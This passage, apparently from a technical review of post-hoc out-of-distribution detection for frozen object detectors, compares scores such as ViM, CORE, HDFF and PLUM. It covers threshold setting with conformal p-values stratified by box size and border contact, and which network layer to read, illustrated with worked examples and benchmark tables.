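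The projection can also help. An unknown animal at $(2.5,2.5,0)$, halfway between horse and cow, stays just as far from both, and the projection removes the noise of the third axis. Whether SDR helps therefore depends on the directions in which unknown objects differ from known ones, which the user can't know in advance.

Another test on a frozen detector gave mixed results. The last layer of Faster R-CNN is a supervised projection from 1,024 features to about 20 logits. Lee and colleagues measured PLUM's unranked distance on both the features and the logits. With MS-COCO as the OoD set, the projection raised AUROC from 59.4 to 78.1 for the PASCAL-VOC detector but lowered it from 87.4 to 85.8 for the BDD100K detector.

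### ViM: measuring what the projection leaves out

If PCA discards the evidence, a score can measure the discarded part. *ViM* (2022) introduced a score that does this and combines the result with the logits. It first shifts the features so that the logits need no added constants. It then finds the principal subspace of the known features, as PCA does, and takes the part $r$ of a new feature that lies outside this subspace. The length of $r$ becomes the logit of an extra, "virtual" class:

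$$S_{\mathrm{ViM}}=-\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}+e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ puts the two quantities on the same scale. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it as the average top logit of known objects divided by their average residual length. According to *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), the principal subspace usually has 1,000 dimensions when features have 2,048 or more entries, and 512 when they have 768 to 2,047. By that rule, the 1,024 features before Faster R-CNN's logits would split into 512 principal dimensions and 512 residual ones.

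In the example, the principal subspace consists of the first two axes. Suppose the weights for horse, cow and car are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5,0)$. The horse mean and the giraffe both get the logits $(5,0,-2.5)$. Known objects have an average residual of about 0.4 and an average top logit of about 5, so $\alpha$ is 12.5. A horse with an average residual has a virtual logit of 5 and a score of about −0.5. The giraffe's virtual logit is 50, and its score is almost exactly −1.

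Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks boxes in the same order as

$$S_{\mathrm{energy}}-\alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

It is therefore the energy score with a penalty for the residual, and a comparison with plain energy shows what the penalty contributes. Lee and colleagues ran both on a frozen Faster R-CNN. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95:

| ID dataset | OoD images | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
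| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 83.55 / 57.40 | 74.61 / 92.02 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 82.64 / 59.70 | 72.24 / 92.54 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 77.47 / 60.03 | 90.44 / 45.80 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 79.23 / 55.95 | 90.66 / 46.95 |

On PASCAL-VOC, ViM's penalty made detection much worse. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes, ViM flags about 97 of the 1,216 boxes on MS-COCO images, while energy flags about 518. On driving scenes, the penalty raised AUROC by 11 to 13 points, but some of the gain may not come from the objects. With BDD100K and OpenImages, ViM's AUROC on boxes of empty background was 25.2 points away from the ideal 50, so the score partly separates the two image collections.

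The residual also depends on where the detector places the box. When Lee and colleagues moved the boxes slightly, ViM's AUROC fell by 11.6 to 12.4 points in all four pairings, while energy's fell by at most 1.6.

### CORE: the direction of the residual

ViM uses only the length of the residual and treats all classes alike. Yang and colleagues see this as its main weakness. Their score, CORE, instead uses the direction of $h_{\perp}$, the part of the feature perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector. With $m_{\hat y}$ as the average direction for known objects of that class, the full score is

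$$S_{\mathrm{CORE}}=\frac{S_{\mathrm{energy}}-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}+\frac{\cos(h_{\perp},m_{\hat y})-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ values are the mean and standard deviation of each part on known training images.

The difference from ViM matters if, for example, all known objects have a third entry near 1 and the giraffe's is −1. ViM computes a residual of length 1 for both the horse and the giraffe, while CORE computes a cosine of 1 for the horse and −1 for the giraffe. In the earlier example, the horses' third entries average 0, so their remainders have no common direction. CORE would have no reliable direction to compare with, but ViM works well.

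Averaged over the five image classifiers, the AUROC was 81.3 for the cosine part alone, 80.6 for energy alone, 84.9 for their sum and 81.6 for ViM. The cosine part was better than energy on all three ImageNet classifiers but worse on both CIFAR-100 classifiers. The average difference in this cosine between known and unknown images was 0.27 and 0.33 on the two transformers, but only 0.05 to 0.09 on the three convolutional networks. The cosine part may therefore work less well with Faster R-CNN, whose ResNet-50 backbone is convolutional.

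CORE needs little data and storage. About 13 images per class were enough on ImageNet, and using all the training images changed AUROC by at most 0.8 points. For a detector with 20 classes and 1,024 features, CORE would store about 20,000 numbers, compared with more than a million for the Mahalanobis distance.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts of the CORE score fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature. But perpendicular parts can still fail together, and they measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the two in two settings. They also say the sum flags an image if either part is abnormal, but a very high energy can offset a poor cosine. They tested CORE only on image classifiers, so its value for detector boxes is unknown.

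### Keeping every dimension

Covariance shrinkage, which PLUM uses, limits the weight of unreliable directions without removing any. In the three-class example, every direction has the same variance within a class, so shrinkage leaves the covariance unchanged. The giraffe's squared Mahalanobis distance from the horse mean is $4^2/0.5^2=64$, while the average for horses is 3.

PLUM applies shrinkage to all 2,048 entries and was tested on Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. With Faster R-CNN, its AUROC values were between 91.5 and 97.5, so a good result doesn't require reducing the number of dimensions. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test PLUM without shrinkage, and much of its gain comes from the layer it uses and its ranking by box size. Shrinkage makes the weights more reliable but doesn't reduce dilution, because the distance still adds up noise from every entry.

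Another approach increases the number of dimensions. Wilson, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that PCA and random projections to fewer dimensions lose information. Their method, HDFF, pools the feature map of each layer $l$ into a vector $v_l$ and multiplies it by a fixed pseudo-random matrix $P_l$, which maps it into a common space that typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions. It then adds up the results:

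$$y=\sum_{l}P_l\,v_l,\qquad P_l^{\top}P_l=I$$

The condition on $P_l$ ensures that $(P_la)^{\top}(P_lb)=a^{\top}b$ for any two vectors, which preserves all angles and distances within a layer. Adding vectors from different layers causes little interference, because random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. HDFF adds the $y$ vectors of all training images of a class to get a class descriptor, and scores a new image by its angle to the nearest descriptor. It needs no covariance matrix or training.

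In the example, the giraffe is at an angle of about 39° to the horse mean both before and after multiplication by $P_l$, so HDFF preserves the evidence, along with any noise from uninformative entries. Its main benefit is that it combines layers whose vectors have different lengths. Wilson and colleagues tested it on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report that it was competitive with the best methods of the time and much faster. They also found that combining layers worked about as well as the best single layer, or better, so there is no need to know in advance which layer is best. A version for detectors could pool each layer inside the box, but they didn't test one.

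## Setting the threshold so that known objects are not rejected unevenly

A frozen detector with a post-hoc score applies two thresholds. The detector discards boxes that fail the confidence threshold, and the system labels a remaining box "unknown" if it fails the OoD threshold. The giraffe labelled "horse" passes the confidence threshold with a confidence of 0.96, but the system flags it as unknown because its PLUM value of 0.002 is below an OoD threshold of 0.05. A known object can fail either threshold, so it may be missing from the output or wrongly labelled "unknown".

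Users usually set the OoD threshold to accept 95% of the known boxes that the detector outputs, so the right value depends on the confidence threshold. Suppose a user sets the OoD threshold while the confidence threshold is 0.5, then lowers the confidence threshold to 0.05. The detector now also outputs low-confidence boxes of known objects, such as half-hidden horses, and these probably have less typical scores. The old OoD threshold would then reject more than 5% of known boxes.

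A badly placed OoD threshold can make a score look much worse than it is. Martinez-Seras and colleagues ran the retrained detector VOS with the threshold from its official code, calculated on BDD100K, and with one calculated on the COCO-OoD test images. On COCO-Mix, switching to the second threshold raised U-REC from 0.062 to 0.163 and lowered A-OSE from 640 to 409. The number of unknown objects with a matching box hardly changed (about 805 and 842), so nearly all of the difference comes from the OoD threshold. But the second threshold has an unfair advantage, because a real user has no test set of unknown objects to set it on.

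### FMap's threshold for each class and stride

FMap sets its thresholds using only known objects. For each class and stride, it places the threshold at the 95th percentile of the correct predictions' distances. If there are 200 correct "horse" predictions at stride 8, the threshold is about the 190th smallest distance. This gives one threshold for each of FMap's 60 groups.

A single threshold for all classes would reject some classes far more often than others. Horses look fairly alike, so their features may lie close to their centre, while the features of potted plants may be more spread out. A threshold that accepts 95% of all known objects could then accept nearly every horse and reject many plants. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in image classifiers. The false-alarm rate differed widely between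 classes with one threshold, but stayed close to 5% with a separate threshold for each predicted class.

Uneven rates also make the overall false alarm rate depend on which objects a camera sees. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of horses and 9% of plants. If both are equally common, the overall rate is 5%, but in a greenhouse where 90% of the known objects are plants, it is 8.2%. Separate thresholds for each class avoid this, as long as the objects in each class look like those used to set the thresholds.

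The drawback is that each threshold is set from fewer examples. In a group of 20 horses, each horse is 5% of the group, so one odd example can move the threshold a lot. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns about this when groups are small or numerous. Martinez-Seras and colleagues describe FMap as setting its thresholds on a validation set, but in their experiments they add the training images to get enough examples for all 60 groups.

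### Why a nominal 95% can reject far more

FMap lowers mAP more than it should with thresholds that accept 95% of known objects. If it rejected 5% of the correct boxes regardless of their confidence, mAP on PASCAL-VOC would fall by about 5%, from the plain detector's 0.750 to roughly 0.71. With L2 distance and a confidence threshold of 0.01, mAP fell by 15% to 0.640 with one cluster per group, and by 29% to 0.529 with ten.

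These percentages are only a rough guide to how many known objects FMap rejects, because the plain detector's mAP may come from a different confidence threshold. Still, MSP on the same detector has an mAP of 0.719, a loss of only 4%. MSP may have an advantage in this comparison because it tends to flag uncertain boxes, which contribute less to mAP.

The likely cause is that FMap sets its thresholds largely on the same training objects that form its centres. A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose a cluster has $m$ training objects, and their features have $D$ independent entries with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared L2 distances from the centre are

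$$D\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\ \text{for a training object},\qquad D\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\ \text{for a new object}$$

With 458 objects in a cluster, the two averages differ by only 0.4%. Splitting the same objects into ten clusters of about 46 raises the difference to 4.4%. This matters in high dimensions because distances there vary little between objects. With 512 independent entries, a threshold that accepts 95% of training objects would accept about 94% of new ones with a single cluster, but only 82% with ten. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect. With 50 independent entries, the threshold would accept about 92% of new objects with ten clusters.

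This could explain much of the gap between one cluster and ten, but it leaves most of the loss with one cluster unexplained. The detector's own training on the same images may explain part of the rest.

One could test both explanations on the PASCAL-VOC test images, which neither the detector nor the clustering has used. New thresholds would be set on half of these images, and the other half would show how many correct boxes the old and new thresholds accept. If the explanations are right, the old thresholds will accept well under 95% of correct boxes, and fewer with ten clusters than with one. Computing the cluster centres on half of the training images and measuring acceptance on the other half would isolate the effect of clustering, because the detector has seen both halves. Comparing U-F1 for one and ten clusters under the new thresholds would show whether using ten clusters improves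 recognition of unknown objects or just rejects more boxes of every kind.

### One threshold for small and large boxes

Scores also vary with box size. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary detection confidence and found that a small and a large box with the same confidence can have different chances of being correct. They divided the boxes of each class into three size groups and corrected the confidences within each group. Their first attempt reduced the mAP of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, on MS-COCO from 40.1 to 35.7, because it gave many boxes with different confidences the same value. A version that preserved the order of confidences within each size group raised mAP to 40.4.

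Lee and colleagues use a simple example to show how the same problem affects an OoD score. Half of the known boxes are small and half are large, and the same is true of the unknown boxes. Distances from known objects follow normal distributions with a variance of 1:

| Box size | Average distance, known | Average distance, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 12 |
| Large | 0 | 2 |

Among boxes of the same size, the difference between an unknown and a known distance has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

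$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(1.414)\approx0.921$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUROC is therefore about 92 for small boxes and 92 for large boxes.

With one threshold for all boxes, AUROC also counts pairs of different sizes. A small unknown box is almost always farther away than a large known box, so the score gets nearly all of those pairs right. A large unknown box, at an average distance of 2, is almost always closer than a small known box at 10, so it gets nearly all of those wrong. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs:

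$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac14\,(0.921+0.921+1+0)\approx0.711$$

A single distance threshold of 11.28 accepts 95% of all known boxes, but it rejects 10% of the small ones and almost none of the large ones. It flags 38% of unknown boxes overall, with 76% of the small ones flagged and none of the large ones. Separate thresholds, at 11.645 for small boxes and 1.645 for large ones, reject 5% of known boxes at each size. They flag 64% of unknown boxes at each size, which is fewer small ones than the single threshold flags but many more large ones.

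### How PLUM ranks a box

PLUM sorts boxes into strata by their size and by whether they touch the image border. The size level of a box with width $w$ and height $h$, in pixels of the network's input, is

$$k=\min\!\left(5,\max\!\left(2,\left\lfloor4+\log_2\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{224}\right\rfloor\right)\right)$$

For a square box, level 2 covers sides below 112 pixels, level 3 covers 112 up to 224, level 4 covers 224 up to 448, and level 5 covers 448 or more. Splitting each level by whether the box touches the image border gives eight strata. Objects at the border are often cut off, so that only the bonnet of a car is visible, for example. This makes their features unusual even when the objects are known.

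Boxes within a stratum can still differ in area by a factor of four or more. PLUM therefore fits a straight line to the raw scores of known boxes in each stratum $g$, with the logarithm of the area $a(b)=wh$ as the input, and subtracts the line's prediction:

$$S(b)=S_{\mathrm{raw}}(b)-\theta_g-\eta_g\log a(b)$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is the negative of PLUM's distance from the nearest class mean, and $\theta_g$ and $\eta_g$ are the intercept and slope of the line. If the line predicts −60 for a box of 120 × 120 pixels and −40 for one of 220 × 220, a raw score of −55 is slightly better than expected for the smaller box but much worse for the larger one.

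The last step compares $S(b)$ with the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of known reference boxes from the same stratum:

$$u(b)=\frac{1+\#\{i:r_i\le S(b)\}}{n+1}$$

For example, if three of 99 reference boxes score no higher than the new box, $u$ is 4/100, or 0.04, which is below 0.05, so PLUM flags the box at the 5% level. Half of the training images supply the class means and covariance, a quarter supply the lines, and the last quarter supply the reference boxes.

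### The guarantee on false alarms

The value $u$ is a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how this construction turns any score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. PLUM applies the construction separately in each stratum. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and Heller, 2021) also frames OoD detection for image classifiers as a hypothesis test.

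The guarantee needs only one assumption about a known test box and the reference boxes of its stratum, which is that their scores are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. The new box is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so, barring ties,

$$P\big(u(b)\le\alpha\big)=\frac{\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate. The scores can have any distribution, and the score doesn't even have to be useful. Random numbers would satisfy the guarantee too, but the system would then flag only about 5% of unknown objects at the 5% level.

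The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of reference boxes. Bates and colleagues point out that a user has only one set, which may be unlucky. Lee and colleagues show that the actual rate for a given set follows a beta distribution if the boxes are independent. In the smallest PASCAL-VOC stratum, with 217 reference boxes, the rate at the 5% level averages 4.6% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. In the largest BDD100K stratum, with 44,333 boxes, the standard deviation is 0.1 points.

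PLUM's reference boxes may not be exchangeable with boxes from new images, because the detector trained on the images they come from. If known objects look more typical in those training images, PLUM will reject too many of them in new images, as FMap seems to. Boxes from the same image also share lighting and background, so they aren't independent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

A second bound, $\alpha+\delta$, doesn't assume exchangeability. The term $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the share of known test boxes below any given low score exceeds the share of reference boxes below that score. Measuring $\delta$ requires known boxes from new images. For Faster R-CNN, it was at most 3.0 percentage points on PASCAL-VOC and 5.2 on BDD100K, compared with 27.0 and 49.1 when all boxes shared one set of references.

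Lee and colleagues also checked whether the false-alarm rate on new images fell within the range expected under exchangeability, for 31 strata across two detectors and two datasets, at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels. The rate was never above the range, but it was below it in 23 of the 93 cases, whereas about five would be expected to fall outside it by chance. PLUM therefore appears to be slightly too lenient with these detectors, the opposite of FMap's apparent problem. One relevant difference is that PLUM takes its class means and reference boxes from separate images, while FMap computes its centres and thresholds on overlapping ones. The new images came from the same datasets, though, and images from a different camera or city could break exchangeability much more seriously.

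### What ranking changes in practice

Lee and colleagues kept PLUM's distance fixed and changed only the group of known boxes used for comparison. These are the results for Faster R-CNN, with AUROC averaged over the two sets of OoD images. The false-alarm columns give the lowest and highest rate in any stratum at the 5% level:

| Comparison group | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC | False alarms, PASCAL-VOC | AUROC, BDD100K | False alarms, BDD100K |
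|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 74.2 | 0.05–20.1% | 94.4 | 0.0–36.6% |
| Same size level | 91.8 | 2.5–6.3% | 96.2 | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size and border contact | 91.8 | 0.8–7.4% | 95.9 | 2.6–5.3% |
| Same, with the line in log area | 93.0 | 0.8–7.5% | 96.3 | 2.6–5.8% |

On PASCAL-VOC, almost all of the gain in AUROC comes from comparing boxes of similar size. Ranking boxes within a stratum doesn't change their order, so the improvement before the line comes only from pairs in different strata, which make up about 83% of all pairs. Size affects AUROC much less on BDD100K, where 87% of the known boxes are small and away from the border. But with size alone, PLUM would still wrongly flag 36.2% of the known boxes in one stratum. Adding border contact reduces the highest rate in any stratum to 5.3%.

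PLUM spreads false alarms more evenly but doesn't reduce their total, which stays at about 5% of known boxes by design. Uneven false alarms also occur with scores that aren't based on distance. With one threshold for all boxes, the energy score wrongly flags 12.6% of known boxes in its worst PASCAL-VOC stratum and 52.9% in its worst BDD100K stratum, and MSP flags 12.9% and 46.0%. Since the guarantee holds for any score, the same ranking could even out their false alarms too.

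Rejecting known objects at the same rate across box sizes and positions does not guarantee an equal chance of catching unknown objects. With PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, PLUM's AUROC away from the border is 84.8 for the smallest boxes and 94.2 for level 4 boxes, but it is 88.6 for level 4 boxes that touch the border. Lee and colleagues suggest that an object cut off by the border may provide less evidence.

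### When border contact raises the AUROC

With Deformable DETR on BDD100K, ranking lowered the average AUROC slightly, from 95.8 with one comparison group to 94.4 with the complete PLUM score, because unknown objects in this benchmark touch the image border much more often than known ones. Among ID boxes, 2.7% touch the border, compared with 31.7% of OoD boxes from MS-COCO and 33.8% from OpenImages. A score that only checks for border contact would have an AUROC of about 65.

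Boxes at the border also tend to have large distances, whether or not the object is known. When all boxes share one comparison group at the 5% level, the system wrongly flags 16.8% of known boxes at the border and 4.6% of the others. Some of the raw distance's AUROC therefore comes from border contact, and PLUM removes that advantage by comparing border boxes only with each other. Splitting the size groups by border contact reduced AUROC for OoD boxes at the border from 95.3 to 90.3 with MS-COCO and from 97.2 to 94.0 with OpenImages. AUROC for the other OoD boxes rose slightly.

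The raw distance's higher AUROC may not carry over to a car's camera, because the difference in border contact probably has more to do with how people frame photographs than with whether an object is unknown. A user who expects unknown objects mostly at the edge of the image could still prefer the raw distance, but would get many more false alarms there. On PASCAL-VOC, where 36.9% of ID boxes touch the border, the complete score raised the AUROC of the same detector from 80.5 to 92.9.

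### Why 68 reference boxes can't support a 1% threshold

With $n$ reference boxes, the lowest possible value of $u$ is $1/(n+1)$, for a box that scores below all of them. A stratum therefore needs at least 99 reference boxes for any box in it to be flagged at the 1% level. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, PLUM has 68 reference boxes for the largest boxes away from the border, which gives a minimum of 1/69, or 1.45%. It has 97 for the largest boxes at the border, which gives a minimum of 1.02%. PLUM therefore can't flag any box in either stratum at the 1% level.

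At the 5% level, 68 reference boxes are enough. The system flags a box if it scores below the third-lowest reference, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3/69, or 4.3%. Lee and colleagues measured a rate of 4.65%. They used 10,000 randomly chosen BDD100K training images, and drawing more images would yield more reference boxes.

The same limit makes it hard to combine PLUM's strata with FMap's separate thresholds for each class. Splitting PLUM's 13,453 reference boxes for PASCAL-VOC across 20 classes and eight strata would leave an average of 84 per group, too few to flag anything at the 1% level. PLUM's guarantee therefore covers size and border contact but not class, so false alarms could still be concentrated in a few classes.

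Images with many boxes need low p-values. If an image contains 20 known objects and the system tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming independence. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe as the expected proportion of false rejections, here known objects among the flagged boxes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values of all $m$ boxes and finding the largest $j$ for which

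$$u_{(j)}\le\frac{j\,q}{m}$$

where $u_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest p-value and $q$ is the chosen rate. It then flags the $j$ boxes with the smallest p-values. With 20 boxes and $q=0.1$, a single unusual box needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower, which requires at least 199 reference boxes. The giraffe's 0.002 would be low enough.

P-values that share reference boxes aren't independent, because an unusual reference set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the average false discovery rate. Lee and colleagues suggest multiple testing as a next step for PLUM but haven't tested it.

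### PLUM's results on the standard benchmark

These are PLUM's AUROC values on the VOS benchmark, together with the best result that Lee and colleagues list for any other method without an external model:

| Detector | ID dataset | OoD images | PLUM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 91.46 | 89.61 (VOS) |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 94.50 | 90.71 (SAFE) |
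| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | MS-COCO | 95.07 | 92.02 (SAFE) |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | OpenImages | 97.51 | 95.28 (SAFE) |
| Deformable DETR | PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 90.74 | 78.95 (SIREN with nearest neighbours) |
| Deformable DETR | PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 95.07 | 97.48 (SAFE) |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | MS-COCO | 93.00 | 87.61 (nearest neighbours) |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | OpenImages | 95.78 | 94.30 (SAFE) |

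PLUM leads in seven of the eight pairings without training a network or changing the detector. But the paper is a preprint, and the team tested its own method. One result also partly reflects the choice of images. With Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, PLUM had an AUROC of 73.5 on boxes of empty background, where a score that responds only to objects would have 50. The 94.50 for that pairing therefore probably overstates how well PLUM recognises unknown objects. In the other three Faster R-CNN pairings, the background AUROC was within 6 points of 50.

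## Choosing which layer to read

PLUM's ranked distance has an average AUROC of 93.0 on PASCAL-VOC when it uses features from the last backbone stage. With features from the layer just before the logits, the same ranked distance reaches only 65.0. Because the detector computes all of its layers for every image, a post-hoc method can use whichever one works best with little extra computation. However, it is difficult to identify that layer without a test set of unknown objects.

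### What the layers represent

The ResNet-50 backbone of Faster R-CNN has four stages, res2 to res5. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how image networks usually progress from edges and simple textures to more complex combinations of them. For a giraffe, a res2 feature might reflect the pattern of its coat, while a res5 feature can reflect the shape of its neck and legs. The feature pyramid then combines the stages into maps for finding and classifying known objects of different sizes.

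Next, the box head flattens the 7 × 7 grid of pyramid features inside a proposal into one vector and passes it through two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2. The logits come from fc2. Each grid cell has its own weights in fc1, so a slight shift of the box can change the activations of both layers even though the object is the same.

### Layers built only for the known classes

Lee and colleagues define a task boundary between a detector's general layers and those that serve only the known classes. In Faster R-CNN it lies between res5 and the feature pyramid, and in Deformable DETR between the backbone and the transformer. After this boundary, training rewards a layer only for helping to find and classify known objects. If neck length doesn't help to separate any known class from the others or from the background, a layer that drops it has the same training loss as one that keeps it, and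 an unknown giraffe may end up with the features of a horse. PLUM therefore reads res5, the deepest layer before the boundary.

This argument shows only that later layers can lose the evidence, not that they do. It also doesn't explain why res5 should keep it, because training for detection normally adjusts res5 too. A likely reason is that such detectors usually start from a backbone already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, including zebras and elephants. The backbone may retain distinctions from that training that PASCAL-VOC doesn't need. Lee and colleagues don't compare it with a backbone trained from scratch, so this explanation is untested.

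### Changing only the layer

To test the argument, Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's distance to each layer in turn and kept the rest of the method the same. The table gives AUROC averaged over MS-COCO and OpenImages as OoD sets, first with one comparison group for all boxes and then with PLUM's ranking:

| Detector | Layer | PASCAL-VOC, unranked | PASCAL-VOC, ranked | BDD100K, unranked | BDD100K, ranked |
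|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | res2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | res3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | res4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | res5 | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | – | – |
| Faster R-CNN | fc1 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | fc2 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |
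| Deformable DETR | Backbone | 80.4 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Deformable DETR | Decoder | 57.6 | 48.8 | 94.3 | 87.6 |

With ranking, AUROC rises through the backbone, peaks at res5 and is lower in every later layer. On PASCAL-VOC, at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of known boxes, the ranked distance flags 63% of OoD boxes with res5 features, 35% with pyramid features and 5% with fc2 features, which is no better than flagging boxes at random.

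The drop is much smaller on BDD100K, where even fc1 reaches 88.2. This may be because the OoD photographs differ so much from driving scenes that a layer can lose a lot of detail and still separate the objects. Deformable DETR's decoder is close to chance on PASCAL-VOC but nearly matches the backbone on BDD100K when neither uses ranking.

The change in performance from the backbone's res5 layer to the feature pyramid has only been measured with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC. For Deformable DETR, Lee and colleagues compare the backbone only with the decoder, the last part of the transformer, so their result can't show where performance falls between the two.

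Early layers do suspiciously well, given that edges and textures should reveal little about whether an object belongs to a known class. With ranking, res2 beats both fc2 and the logits on BDD100K. Part of this may come from differences between image datasets. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that early layers are good at detecting covariate shift, a change in how images look while the classes stay the same.

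The separate results for the two OoD sets fit this explanation. With PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, the ranked AUROC is almost flat across the four backbone stages, at 93.3, 94.0, 93.4 and 94.5. PLUM could partly separate these two collections using boxes of empty background. With PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, where PLUM's background result was close to chance, the AUROC rises across the same stages from 80.4 to 82.8, 86.1 and 91.5, then falls to 82.4 for the pyramid and 64.8 for fc2. The advantage of res5 over the earlier stages is therefore larger with MS-COCO, the pairing that depends less on image style, which makes the result more convincing.

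### Why the layer and the ranking depend on each other

The unranked distance on fc2 has an AUROC of 58.5 on PASCAL-VOC. Moving to res5 alone adds 15.7 points, and ranking alone adds 6.5. Doing both adds 34.5 points, much more than the sum of 22.2.

This happens because ranking can only expose a separation that already exists among boxes of similar size. In the earlier example with small and large boxes, unknown objects were 2 units farther from known objects at each size, and ranking raised AUROC from 71 to 92. If they were only 0.5 units farther, AUROC within each size would be

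$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.638$$

With one comparison group, it would be $\tfrac14(0.638+0.638+1+0)\approx0.569$, so ranking would add only 7 points. Ranking helps little at a layer such as fc2, where known and unknown boxes of the same size have similar distances. At res5, it adds 18.8 points because differences in box size had been obscuring a strong separation between known and unknown boxes.

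Choosing a layer before adding ranking can lead a developer to the wrong one. Without ranking, the logits have an AUROC of 78.0 on PASCAL-VOC, compared with 74.2 for res5, so the developer would pick the logits. Adding ranking would then lower the AUROC slightly to 76.9, and the developer would never try res5 with ranking, which reaches 93.0. This mistake is unlikely on BDD100K, because res5 leads there with or without ranking.

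### The objection from neural collapse

Research on image classifiers seems to point the other way. In the last layers of a trained classifier, the features of each class tend to contract around their mean, an effect called neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measure it mainly with

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,S_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

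where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes, $S_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. A low value means strong collapse, with tight classes relative to the distances between them. In VGG17, a convolutional network that they trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with stronger collapse were better at OoD detection, with a correlation of 0.77.

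Harun and colleagues also built networks that separate the two kinds of layer. A training term spreads out the encoder's features, and fixed weights in the projector that follows encourage collapse. With VGG17, NC1 was 2.18 in the encoder and 0.39 in the projector. Averaged over eight OoD datasets, FPR95 was 87.6 for the encoder and 65.1 for the projector, so the later, more specialised layer was better for detecting unknown images.

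But the later layer, the projector, had also lost information about unknown classes. Harun and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take one layer's output as input, on labelled images of those classes. The probes misclassified 41.9% of test images using the encoder's output and 66.4% using the projector's. This part of the result agrees with the task-boundary argument.

A later layer can lose information about an unknown object and still make it easier to flag, because recognising that an object is unknown takes less information than identifying it. Suppose horses vary along some direction in feature space with a standard deviation of 2, and a giraffe is 3 units from their mean, or 1.5 standard deviations. A later layer might shrink the standard deviation to 0.2 and the giraffe's distance to 1. The giraffe is then closer in absolute terms but 5 standard deviations away, so it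 is easier to flag. This collapse harms detection only if it moves the giraffe into the range where horses usually fall.

Lee and colleagues cite this research as showing that a trained probe can still detect unknown inputs from later layers. They reply that PLUM has no trained probe, and that a plain distance dilutes evidence that lies in only a few directions. The citation goes slightly beyond the experiment, because Harun and colleagues describe probes for classifying the new classes, while their detection results use the energy score, computed from logits. However, they report separate error rates on known classes for the encoder and the projector, which suggests that they fitted a classifier to each.

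The detector results still support the reply about dilution. The logits are computed from fc2, so they can't contain any evidence that fc2 lacks. Yet the energy score, which uses only the logits, has an average AUROC of 83.1 on PASCAL-VOC, while the ranked distance on fc2 of the same detector reaches only 65.0. Much of the drop after the task boundary must therefore come from using a score that doesn't suit those layers. These results don't show how much evidence the layers themselves have lost. Training the same small classifier on res5 and on fc2 of one frozen detector could help measure that loss, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

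### Layer comparisons outside object detection

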